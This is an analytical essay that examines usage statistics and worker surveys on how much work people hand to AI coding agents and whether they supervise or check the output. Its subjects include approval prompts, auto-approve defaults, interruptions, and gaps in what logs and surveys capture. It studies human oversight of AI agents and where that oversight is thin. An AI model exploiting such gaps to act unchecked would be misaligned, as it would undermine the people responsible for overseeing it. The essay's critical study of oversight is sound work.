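Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of all individual users' output. A few heavy users can dominate such totals, as in the example of the ten workers. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex wrote 88.3% of all tokens, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%. Even at OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits, the average worker's share was just over 85%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

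Token shares also exaggerate how much work has moved to agents. An agent that rewrites a file three times produces three times the text for one result. And using Codex doesn't always mean using an agent. About 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, while 22% of ChatGPT turns used at least one.

To estimate the size of the tasks, Johnston and colleagues had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read Codex conversations. They asked it how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to complete the request without AI, excluding waiting time. The conversations came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so the estimates don't cover organisations.

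OpenAI reports that in May 2026, 80.6% of these users made at least one request that the model estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share who made a request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

The researchers tested the model's time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website that records how fast people solve each problem. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates were also longer than the solvers' times, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to the solvers being unusually fast.

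This test supports the claim that the model can distinguish small tasks from large ones. It is much weaker evidence that the model's time estimates are accurate, and the published shares depend on their accuracy. If the model overestimates by 50%, it counts a 45-minute task as longer than an hour. Codeforces problems are also self-contained and precisely stated, unlike a request to repair the login page of a large website. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

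A constant error would distort the levels more than the trend. But part of the rise since December may come from heavier use, because the figures count users who made *at least one* long request, and people who make more requests are more likely to be counted. If one request in twenty is long, someone who makes ten requests a month has a 40% chance of being counted and someone who makes forty has an 87% chance, even though the same share of their requests is long.

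The estimates also cover the work people asked for, whether or not Codex completed it. We can't infer much about the rest of a person's use from one long request, because the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to exceed an hour. People seem to hand over the large piece of work first and then ask for smaller changes.

### The time before the agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months.

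Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so the company doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may also have come to trust the tool or tried more ambitious projects. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

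Nearly all of the growth was therefore in a tiny fraction of turns, and almost nobody ordinarily runs an agent for 45 minutes. Running time is also an imperfect measure of delegation, because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, and an agent could do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them is weak evidence that agents could handle more freedom.

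*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on long turns. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that publishes their agents' logs. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. These developers are early adopters who work in public, and they used several agents, so the result can't extend Anthropic's series, but it makes it less likely that very long turns are peculiar to one company's data.

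The number of actions an agent takes, unlike the time it works, doesn't depend on the machine's speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes over a hundred. People who seemed to be novices at the task got about five actions per prompt, while experts got twelve. According to a model's classification of the sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. So a long run of unattended actions can still follow a plan that a person chose.

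Turn length also doesn't show how many agents run at once. Johnston and colleagues added up the running time of all of a user's Codex agents. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours in total, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. That is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, and the more agents a person runs at once, the less attention each can get. Both companies' running times leave out work that a script starts with no one present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

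### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Those who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Interruptions rose as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

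The heaviest users in these figures may have differed from everyone else from the start, so the figures may not show a typical person growing more confident. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions, or tool calls, that agents took through its API. A Claude model classified 73% of them as having a person involved in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

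Anthropic warns that these shares are upper bounds. When its staff checked the labels by hand, they found that the model was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involved, but that it sometimes labeled an action as involving a human when none was. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages written by people who aren't supervising it. The sample also consists of single actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for far more than one that sends a daily email. The 73% figure therefore means that at most 73% of the sampled actions had a human in the loop, not that 73% of agents do.

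### Whether experienced users still supervise

If experienced users approve fewer actions, they might be paying less attention. Anthropic argues that they have changed how they supervise instead. The argument has four steps:

1. With experience, people let Claude run without approval more often.
2. They also interrupt it more often.
3. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets Claude run must step in when something goes wrong.
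4. The rise in interruptions is therefore a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the work.

Anthropic concludes that these users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. It says good oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters, and advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

The increase in auto-approval is well supported, though Anthropic acknowledges that some of it may come from people changing a default that never suited them. The increase in interruptions is harder to interpret. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and their turns may contain more actions, which gives them more chances to interrupt. If experienced users averaged twelve actions per turn and new users five, interrupting 9% of turns would come to about 0.75 interruptions per hundred actions for experienced users, against 1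 for new users. This comparison is rough, because being expert at a task is not the same as being used to Claude Code, but it shows that people could interrupt more per turn while interrupting less per action.

The third step assumes that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt, but group averages can't show this. If all sessions had the same number of turns, experienced users could interrupt 15% of turns in the 60% of sessions without auto-approve, never interrupt in the other 40%, and still have an overall rate of 9%. Nobody would be watching the auto-approved work. This extreme case is unlikely, but it fits both published numbers.

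People also interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that someone was following the work. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements.

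Even a justified interruption shows only that the person was paying attention at that moment. A programmer might stop Claude in its second minute because it has opened the wrong folder, then go to lunch and accept the result an hour later without checking it. Another might let it work without interruption and read every changed line at the end. The first programmer would seem more careful if we judged them only by how often they interrupted.

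In Baumann and colleagues' logs, most objections seem to come after the agent has stopped. Developers interrupted in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but answered with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure in 45.7%. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes, and developers had decided not to keep most of the rest. The model that labelled the objections may have made mistakes, and people can discard code without reading it. Still, interruptions seem to be a small part of how developers respond to agents. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, because people can supervise without approving each action, but it weakens the case for using interruptions as evidence of it.

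Agents can also stop on their own to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely ask. Both findings can be true if users interrupt even more rarely, for example if an agent asks a question in 7% of turns and users interrupt 5%. A question gives the user a chance to supervise, but the agent may ask about a minor detail, such as the colour of a button, and not about a risky action, such as deleting a database.

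Developers who approve an agent's actions without looking closely may still review its code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and a paid survey platform, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general. Careful code review doesn't entirely make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

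*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, describes supervision as starting when people configure the agent and plan the work, and continuing as they verify results. Counts of approvals and interruptions don't include the time people spend writing careful instructions.

Anthropic's argument has less support for agents that run through the API. Human involvement falls from 87% on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones, which the company sees as a similar pattern. But the data show no matching rise in interruptions to suggest that people supervise in another way. Customers may review the results in their own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

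### Approval rates and the change of default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company suspects that many people approve prompts without reading them, a problem it calls "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people approve commands without reading them. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 97%, but someone who reads none and occasionally clicks "no" after changing their mind may do the same. To tell them apart, we would need to know which commands each person refused. The rate may have risen from 93% because people became less attentive, or because better models proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

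Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read many of these plans, so they don't approve everything Claude Code shows them without reading it. But a plan gives users more to discuss than a command to list the files in a folder, and rejecting a plan may be the easiest way to ask for a change.

The approval rate also excludes every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. People who would have approved everything are probably the most likely to turn prompts off, so the share of *all* actions that go ahead without a human objection may be higher than 97%.

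Anthropic then changed the default permission setting. In March 2026 it had introduced auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of actions, as an option that administrators could enable on Team plans. The default still required approval for each file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On August 7 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. It has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

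Before August, people who worked without approval prompts had usually changed a setting, which was some evidence that they trusted the agent. Now they may have just kept the default, and people who want prompts have to choose them. A jump in automatic approval after August 14 would therefore not be a sign of growing trust, just as the Census Bureau's new wording was not a sign of new AI users.

The approval rate now describes a different set of decisions. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, an approval rate of 97%. Under the new default, software approves 900 harmless commands and leaves the other 100 to her. If she refuses the same 30, her approval rate drops to 70%, even though her judgments haven't changed. Her rate could instead rise if the software blocks the commands she would have refused. In either case, the rate can't be compared with the earlier 93% and 97%.

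The change allows a test of Anthropic's argument about experience. If approving each action was the reason new users rarely interrupted, people who start in auto mode should interrupt in more than 5% of turns from their first sessions. If they interrupt no more often than earlier beginners did, the approval prompts were probably not the reason.

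## What usage records cannot show about checking

AI companies can count approvals and interruptions because they happen inside the companies' own products. Much checking happens elsewhere, often later and by someone who never opened the product. Suppose an analyst pastes three industry reports into the Claude chat app and has Claude draft a two-page market summary for a paper going to her company's board.

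| What someone might do | What Anthropic would have on record |
|---|---|
| The analyst reads the draft in the chat window | The draft and the time until her next message, but not whether she read it |
| She asks Claude where a growth figure came from | Her question and the answer |
| She looks the figure up in the original report | Nothing |
| She moves the draft to a document and corrects a market share | Nothing |
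| She asks ChatGPT to look for errors | Nothing; OpenAI would have the text but might not know that Claude wrote it |
| The head of strategy compares the summary with the company's sales data | Nothing |
| The finance director signs off the board paper | Nothing, though the company may keep a record |
| A board member queries a number at the meeting | Nothing, though the minutes may mention it |

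Her question to Claude is the only clear evidence of a check. If she had done everything else in the table but not asked that question, her conversation could look exactly like that of a colleague who put the draft into the board paper unread, and nobody could tell them apart from the logs.

### Why the logs miss checks

In *The AI Fluency Index*, a study of how people work with Claude in chat, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that only 11 of the 24 behaviours on its list for safe and effective work with AI are observable in a conversation. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat, and Anthropic considers them arguably some of the most consequential. Users may also compare Claude's claims with what they already know without typing anything. In *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, written for workplaces and colleges, Anthropic asks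 teams whether they really evaluate AI output in the conversation or afterwards.

Usage logs show how much there is to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the estimate is based on the average number of tokens per session, so it would be the same whether or not anyone read the output. People are unlikely to read that much, but the estimate doesn't show which parts they skip.

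Waiting time is just as ambiguous a sign of checking. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. During that time, the person might be studying the agent's last answer, directing another agent or taking a break.

With API traffic, Anthropic can miss even a check that Claude carries out. Suppose the analyst's company builds its own tool, which sends Claude one request to draft the summary and another to compare the draft with the source reports. Anthropic can't link the two requests, so the comparison may look like an unrelated task.

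A company's tool might hold an AI's draft until a manager approves it. Anthropic warns that an agent that seems to work alone may have human review "downstream that we cannot observe". Its interviews at 58 customer companies include a case of heavy checking after automation. Inc. Russia reports that employees at one company kept spending more than ten minutes checking individual applications, although two minutes would have been enough. A record of the AI's work alone would not show how long they spent checking, or whether they checked at all.

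Anthropic looks for signs of safeguards in API requests. In its sample of almost a million agent actions, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Limiting which files an agent can open doesn't check its work, so people may have checked far fewer than 80% of the actions. As with the 73% for human involvement, Anthropic treats the 80% as an upper bound. It also can't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, really take place, so an apparently unsupervised trade could be part of a test.

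Anthropic's records also cover only its own models, while many of the 58 companies use other providers too, according to Inc. Russia. If the analyst has ChatGPT draft the summary and asks Claude to check it, Anthropic's labelling model might treat the draft as her own writing and label the conversation "validation". So the validation count may include some real checks of AI output, but Anthropic would struggle to say how many.

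Claude labels the data in Anthropic's study of agents, and errors in those labels are hard to find because privacy constraints prevent the researchers from inspecting the data manually. They compare the labels with internal data where possible and let Claude answer "not inferable". The success rates in Anthropic's Economic Index are also Claude's judgements, so they don't show whether the user checked the result.

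The logs probably miss more checking in some fields than in others. A programmer can have Claude Code run tests in the same session, while a lawyer may look up a citation in a separate database. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. If we compared only logged checks, programmers could seem more careful than lawyers who check just as much.

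### Checks that appear in conversations

For the Fluency Index, Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations held in Claude's chat app from January 20 to 26, 2026. It included only conversations with several exchanges and screened out greetings, test messages and small talk. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify each of the 11 behaviours separately as present or absent in each conversation.

Three of the behaviours involve evaluating what Claude wrote. The table shows how often they occurred and how the rates differed when Claude produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

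| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying context that Claude might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioning reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checking facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Of the three, checking facts is closest to checking as defined here. A user who supplies missing context may just be telling Claude something new, for example that the company left a market last year.

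A conversation can include more than one of the three behaviours, so adding the rates could count it more than once. The share of conversations with at least one is between 20.3%, the highest single rate, and 44.8%, the sum of all three. If the labels are right, more than half of the conversations therefore contained no visible evaluation of these kinds. Visible checks are probably rarer across all chats, because the sample leaves out conversations in which the user never replied to the first answer.

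Labelling errors matter more for a rare behaviour than for a common one. Suppose users checked facts in 50 of 1,000 conversations. If the model found 45 of them but also wrongly marked 4% of the other 950, the measured rate would be about 8.3% instead of 5%. Missed checks could also make the measured rate too low. Anthropic reviewed 200 of the screened-out conversations by hand, but its published account gives no accuracy figures for the 11 labels. Most rates varied by only 1 to 5 percentage points from day to day, which suggests that the labels are consistent but doesn't show that they are correct.

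Users gave Claude more direction when it produced an artifact. They clarified their goal in 64% of these conversations, compared with 49.3% of the others, and were also more likely to specify a format and give examples. Yet all three evaluating behaviours were less common. Fact-checking was lower by 3.7 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. The sample included 1,209 conversations with artifacts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

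Anthropic offers several possible explanations. Users may see less reason to question work that looks finished. Factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's screens. Users may also check the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

If polish discourages people from checking artifacts, more errors go undetected. If people test artifacts elsewhere, they may check them more thoroughly than ordinary answers. The published comparison combines code and documents. Separate figures would help tell these explanations apart, because people can check code by running it but have to read a report.

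The Economic Index for June 2026 uses "artifact" more broadly than the Fluency Index, for the main output of any conversation, including a simple explanation. Anthropic found an artifact of this kind in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, compared with 12.3% under the Fluency Index's narrower definition. The lower rates of checking apply only to that 12.3%.

### Why augmentation doesn't mean checking

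In the Economic Index, augmentation was more common than automation in chat in February 2026, though not in API traffic in 2025. Augmentation keeps a person involved, at least in the sense that they usually continue the conversation, but an involved person doesn't necessarily check the work. The Index therefore doesn't show that people check most of what Claude produces.

The analyst could send a dozen messages about the length, tone and headings of her summary without asking whether any figure is right. Asking Claude how interest-rate swaps work also counts as augmentation, but the person asking may believe the answer without checking it.

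In the Fluency Index, users refined their work over several exchanges in 85.7% of conversations, but visibly checked facts in only 8.7%. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations where they refined their work, and in 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic reports that refinement was the behaviour most strongly correlated with the others it measured.

Part of this relationship may come from the definitions. Anthropic defines refinement as building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response, so questioning an answer often counts as refinement. Conversation length may also contribute, because longer conversations contain more answers to challenge. If users challenged 2% of answers whether or not they refined, they would challenge at least one answer in 4% of conversations with two answers and in 18% of those with ten.

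Conversations with artifacts are the clearest evidence against treating involvement as a sign of checking. Users refined their work, one measure of involvement, in 94.1% of these conversations, compared with 84.5% of the others, but they visibly evaluated Claude's work less.

People do check some automated work. A translator might have Claude translate a page from a single instruction, which counts as automation, and then compare every sentence with the original. In a feedback loop, running Claude's code is itself a check, so some of the clearest evidence of checking in the logs comes from conversations that Anthropic classes as automation.

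The split between automation and augmentation therefore can't show how much people check. Even if every label were right, people could be checking nearly all of their automated work and little of the rest, or the reverse.

### Linking usage to survey answers

AI companies could fill some of these gaps by asking users what they do with the output. In *Announcing the Anthropic Economic Index Survey*, Anthropic (2026) introduced a survey of Claude users that it can combine with their usage data. Each month, Anthropic invites a small random group of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old.

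For the June edition of the Index, Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. It randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person from chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. The respondents aren't representative of workers in general. About 30% worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

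The link lets researchers compare how people use Claude with what they say about its effects. For example, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and the share was roughly the same among those who automated a lot and those who automated little. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skills.

The small number of sessions per person also makes such comparisons less precise. If someone automates half of their sessions, a sample of five has a 37.5% chance of containing either at most one automated session or at least four. Misclassifying people this way tends to hide real differences between heavy and light automators. The problem is smaller for respondents with 20 sampled sessions.

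A similar comparison could test whether people who automate more check less, but neither the announcement nor the main text of the June results mentions a question about checking. Anthropic lists questions about people's work, changes in their role or organisation, expectations for the next year and hopes for an economy shaped by AI. The June results also cover job security, pay, productivity and learning.

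A later Anthropic study also combined usage data with survey answers, this time about well-being. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, and 624 of them answered again in September, according to Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026). Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that time spent using Claude was almost unrelated to reported well-being, while people who said they used AI intentionally tended to report higher well-being. People who feel good about their lives may also describe their habits more favourably. Still, the study suggests that asking people how they use AI can reveal differences that the amount of use doesn't.

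A survey question about checking habits would still show how many people check, not how many outputs are checked. Researchers could better estimate the rate per output by asking about one of the sampled sessions, such as the one that produced the market summary: "Before anyone used this, did you check its figures against a source?" They could then compare the answer with the label on the same session. The analyst could describe her own checks, but she might not know whether the finance director read the board paper before signing it.

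## What workers say about checking AI output

Surveys can capture checks that logs miss, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. In the largest survey, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they verify its accuracy most of the time or always, so at least 22% gave both answers.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Of the respondents, 32,352 had jobs, and those who used AI at work answered questions about how they used it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid for the study. The university's researchers say they worked independently.

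They recruited people through online research panels and matched each country's sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, but these were not probability samples. The researchers acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies include too many university graduates. They surveyed about 1,000 people in every country, whatever its population, so the overall results describe an average across countries better than they describe the world's workers.

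One set of questions began "At your work, how often have you…" and listed things people might prefer not to admit. For "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The 66% figure includes everyone who didn't answer "never", and more than a third of them answered "rarely".

The question about relying on AI output without evaluating it has no time limit, so the 66% of employees who report doing this should include anyone who sent one AI-written email without reading it in 2023 and has checked everything since. The wording in the report's summary, that two in three employees "report relying on" AI output without evaluating it, makes it sound like a habit.

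A second set of questions, beginning "In your work, how often do you…", covered behaviour that reflects well on the respondent. Asked how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it", 56% answered most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 4% never. Fewer people, 48%, said they "critically evaluate" the output most of the time or always.

The researchers also asked how often people had "made mistakes in your work due to AI". Of those who answered, 44% said never, 25% said rarely and 31% said sometimes or more often, so 56% reported at least one such mistake. These answers are a poor measure of checking because an error can survive a careful check. People can also report only the errors that someone noticed, so an employee who never checks might truthfully say he knows of none.

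Press reports changed the meaning of both results. Euronews (2025) reported that 56% made mistakes "without subsequent fact-checking", a condition that isn't in the question. Bailiwick Express reported that in the UK 54% made mistakes and 58% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. But that second question was about evaluating the output, which could also mean judging whether a letter is polite enough.

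Students seemed less careful than employees. Among students who use AI, 76% had relied on its output without evaluating it. But students also had more chances to skip a check, because 83% of them used AI for their studies at least every few months, compared with 58% of employees for work. Gillespie and colleagues found that frequent use strongly predicted complacent or inappropriate use, and adjusted for it when comparing groups of employees.

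The study is the fourth in a series that began in 2020, and Gillespie and colleagues' project page still presents the 2025 edition. The responses are now almost two years old, so they predate much of the growth in the use of agents.

### How confidence relates to critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers. All of them used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). The workers described 936 specific examples of using AI at work, rather than their general habits, and reported when they thought critically and how much effort it took.

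Workers can remember what they did with a particular report more easily than they can estimate how often they check reports in general. But the 936 examples can't be used to estimate what share of AI output workers check, because people choose which examples to share, and a difficult report that needed a lot of checking may come to mind before a routine email. Someone who uses AI fifty times a day also contributes about as many examples as someone who uses it once a week.

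The study's main results concern confidence. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, summarise how three kinds of confidence were related to reported critical thinking:

- People who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking.
- People who were more confident that they could do the task without AI reported more.
- People who were more confident that they could evaluate the AI's output also reported more.

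General trust in AI made no significant difference.

Critical thinking in the survey includes more than checking. Workers said they thought critically mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for example by verifying outputs, but they also refined answers and fitted them into their own work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a paper on designing AI tools that prompt people to think for themselves, cites the survey and notes that workers described a move from gathering information to verifying it, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

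These results don't show that confidence in AI causes people to stop checking. A worker who has received a hundred correct meeting summaries from an AI may sensibly check the next one less, and the same AI may be reliable at summaries but unreliable on tax law. People who consider themselves capable may also describe themselves as careful, which would link self-confidence to *reported* critical thinking regardless of what they actually did.

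Gillespie and colleagues also scored how critically people engage with AI, based on five questions that include the one on verifying accuracy. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly scored higher, while those who trusted AI more at work scored lower. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that general trust made no significant difference, but they also measured confidence in the AI for the particular task, which may capture most of the effect of trust. Both studies rely on people's own reports of what they do and why, and Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their results.

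### Two surveys with weaker designs

Resume Now, a company that sells a résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025 through Pollfish, an online survey platform. It reports that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. That figure combines two answers:

- 18% usually trust the output as it is.
- 17% review it only when something seems off.

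Another 25% review output most of the time and 40% review it every time, so the company could have announced that 65% of workers usually or always review AI output.

The second of the two answers describes what prompts a review, not how often one happens. Someone has to look at a draft to notice that something seems off, so a person who reads every draft but investigates only the suspicious ones could choose either that answer or "every time".

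It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing. In the same survey, 42% said they had not used AI tools for work, and another 17% said they had not yet but planned to. If all 1,012 people answered, most were describing something they had never done at work. If only AI users answered, the 35% is a share of those users, though the company presents it as a share of all workers.

SHRM, the US professional association for human resources staff, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026 for *Navigating AI in the Workplace*. It used another company's online panel and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. Some results come from a smaller group of 2,030 people. SHRM also sells AI training, which the report advertises.

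In this survey, 65% of workers reported spending moderate to significant effort reviewing and editing AI output, a figure that doesn't separate checking from editing. Workers also estimated that they spend about four hours a week fixing AI output. That estimate excludes time spent checking output that turns out to be right, and workers who miss errors will spend less time fixing them.

Time spent on corrections rose with seniority, from three hours a week for non-managers to six for directors and above. Directors said AI assists with 63% of their work, compared with 34% for non-managers. Assuming the two groups work similar hours, they spent roughly the same time on corrections for a given amount of AI-assisted work, so the six hours are not evidence that directors examine each output more closely.

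### How the same behaviour produces opposite headlines

Suppose a human resources officer has AI draft 200 letters in a year. She reads 180 of them before sending them and sends the other 20 unread. For 60 of the 180, she also compares the dates and salaries with personnel files. The table shows how she might answer the surveys.

| Survey | Wording | Share of respondents | The officer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
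| Gillespie and colleagues | "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | 66% at least rarely | Rarely, so she is in the 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | "Verify the accuracy of AI output before using it" | 56% most of the time or always | Sometimes, so she is outside the 56% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | "Critically evaluate the output of AI" | 48% most of the time or always | Depends on whether reading a letter is enough |
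| Resume Now | Review it every time | 40% | No |
| Resume Now | Review it most of the time | 25% | Yes |
| SHRM | Moderate to significant effort reviewing and editing | 65% | Depends on what she considers moderate |

A newspaper could accurately say that the same worker has relied on AI output without evaluating it, that she usually reviews it, or that she doesn't usually verify it.

Questions about whether someone has *ever* skipped a check produce high figures, which rise the more people use AI. If workers skipped checks on a random 1% of outputs, 87% of them would have skipped at least one after 200 outputs. Nearly all of these workers could also truthfully say that they check most of the time. A single skipped check also means a worker can't truthfully say they "always" check.

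Much of the apparent disagreement between the 66% in the Melbourne study and the 35% from Resume Now arises because the first figure includes people with a single lapse, while the second leaves out those who review most of the time. A closer comparison is between people who claim no lapses. In the Melbourne study, 34% said they had never relied on output without evaluating it, and in Resume Now's survey 40% said they review it every time. The surveys covered different countries and dates, and possibly different groups of people, so the six-point gap may mean little.

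The verb in the question also affects the answers. "Review" could mean reading something through, while "verify" suggests comparing it with a source. In the Melbourne study, the share of people who said they regularly verify accuracy was eight points higher than the share who said they regularly critically evaluate output, although "evaluate" might seem less demanding than "verify". "Critically" may set a higher standard, or "before using it" may remind people of a specific moment when they check. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so this difference is better evidence of the effect of wording than any comparison between surveys.

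Words such as "sometimes" are also imprecise. If we take the answers on verifying accuracy at face value, and assume that "most of the time or always" means 50% to 100% of outputs and "rarely or sometimes" means 0% to 50%, the average worker would verify between 28% and 76% of outputs. The share of all outputs that workers verify could fall outside this range, because the heaviest users may check more or less than the rest.

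### How reliable the answers are

People may want to look careful, even in an anonymous survey, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that their results may understate complacent use for this reason. This would make the 66% too low and the 56% too high, so workers would seem more careful than they are.

In their study, 47% of employees admitted using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% said they had seen or heard of other people doing so, which fits this suspicion. But this gap could appear even if everyone answered honestly, because many employees may have heard about the same colleague. The questions also cover inappropriate use in general, so we can't use them to estimate how much people exaggerate their checking.

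People may remember checking AI output more or less often than they did. A person may forget glancing at a short email and finding nothing wrong, but remember an afternoon spent tracing a false citation. To answer the broad questions in the Melbourne study, people had to sum up months or years of such moments. Asking for particular examples, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

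Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether a glance counts as a check. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites earlier reports that nonprofessionals who write programs for their own use "eyeball" AI output. It also cites an experiment in which people solving reasoning problems accepted answers they were less confident in when the problems took longer. If people treat AI output the same way, they may examine a forty-page report less thoroughly than a short email and still report having checked both.

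Workers may also misjudge how well they check AI output. In the Melbourne study, 55% of all respondents agreed that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, while only 39% had any training or education in AI. The survey didn't test whether people could find errors, and a person doesn't always need AI training to do so. For example, someone who knows enough about employment law can correct an AI's answer about it.

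SHRM tested knowledge of AI with eight questions. Directors and above were much more likely than other staff to call themselves advanced or expert users, yet test scores were fairly equal across job levels. Senior staff might also overrate their checking, though the test didn't measure that. SHRM suggests that people with high scores are more likely to evaluate AI output critically. Its evidence is that they rated critical thinking as more important, but people can value critical thinking and still send out a draft without reading it.

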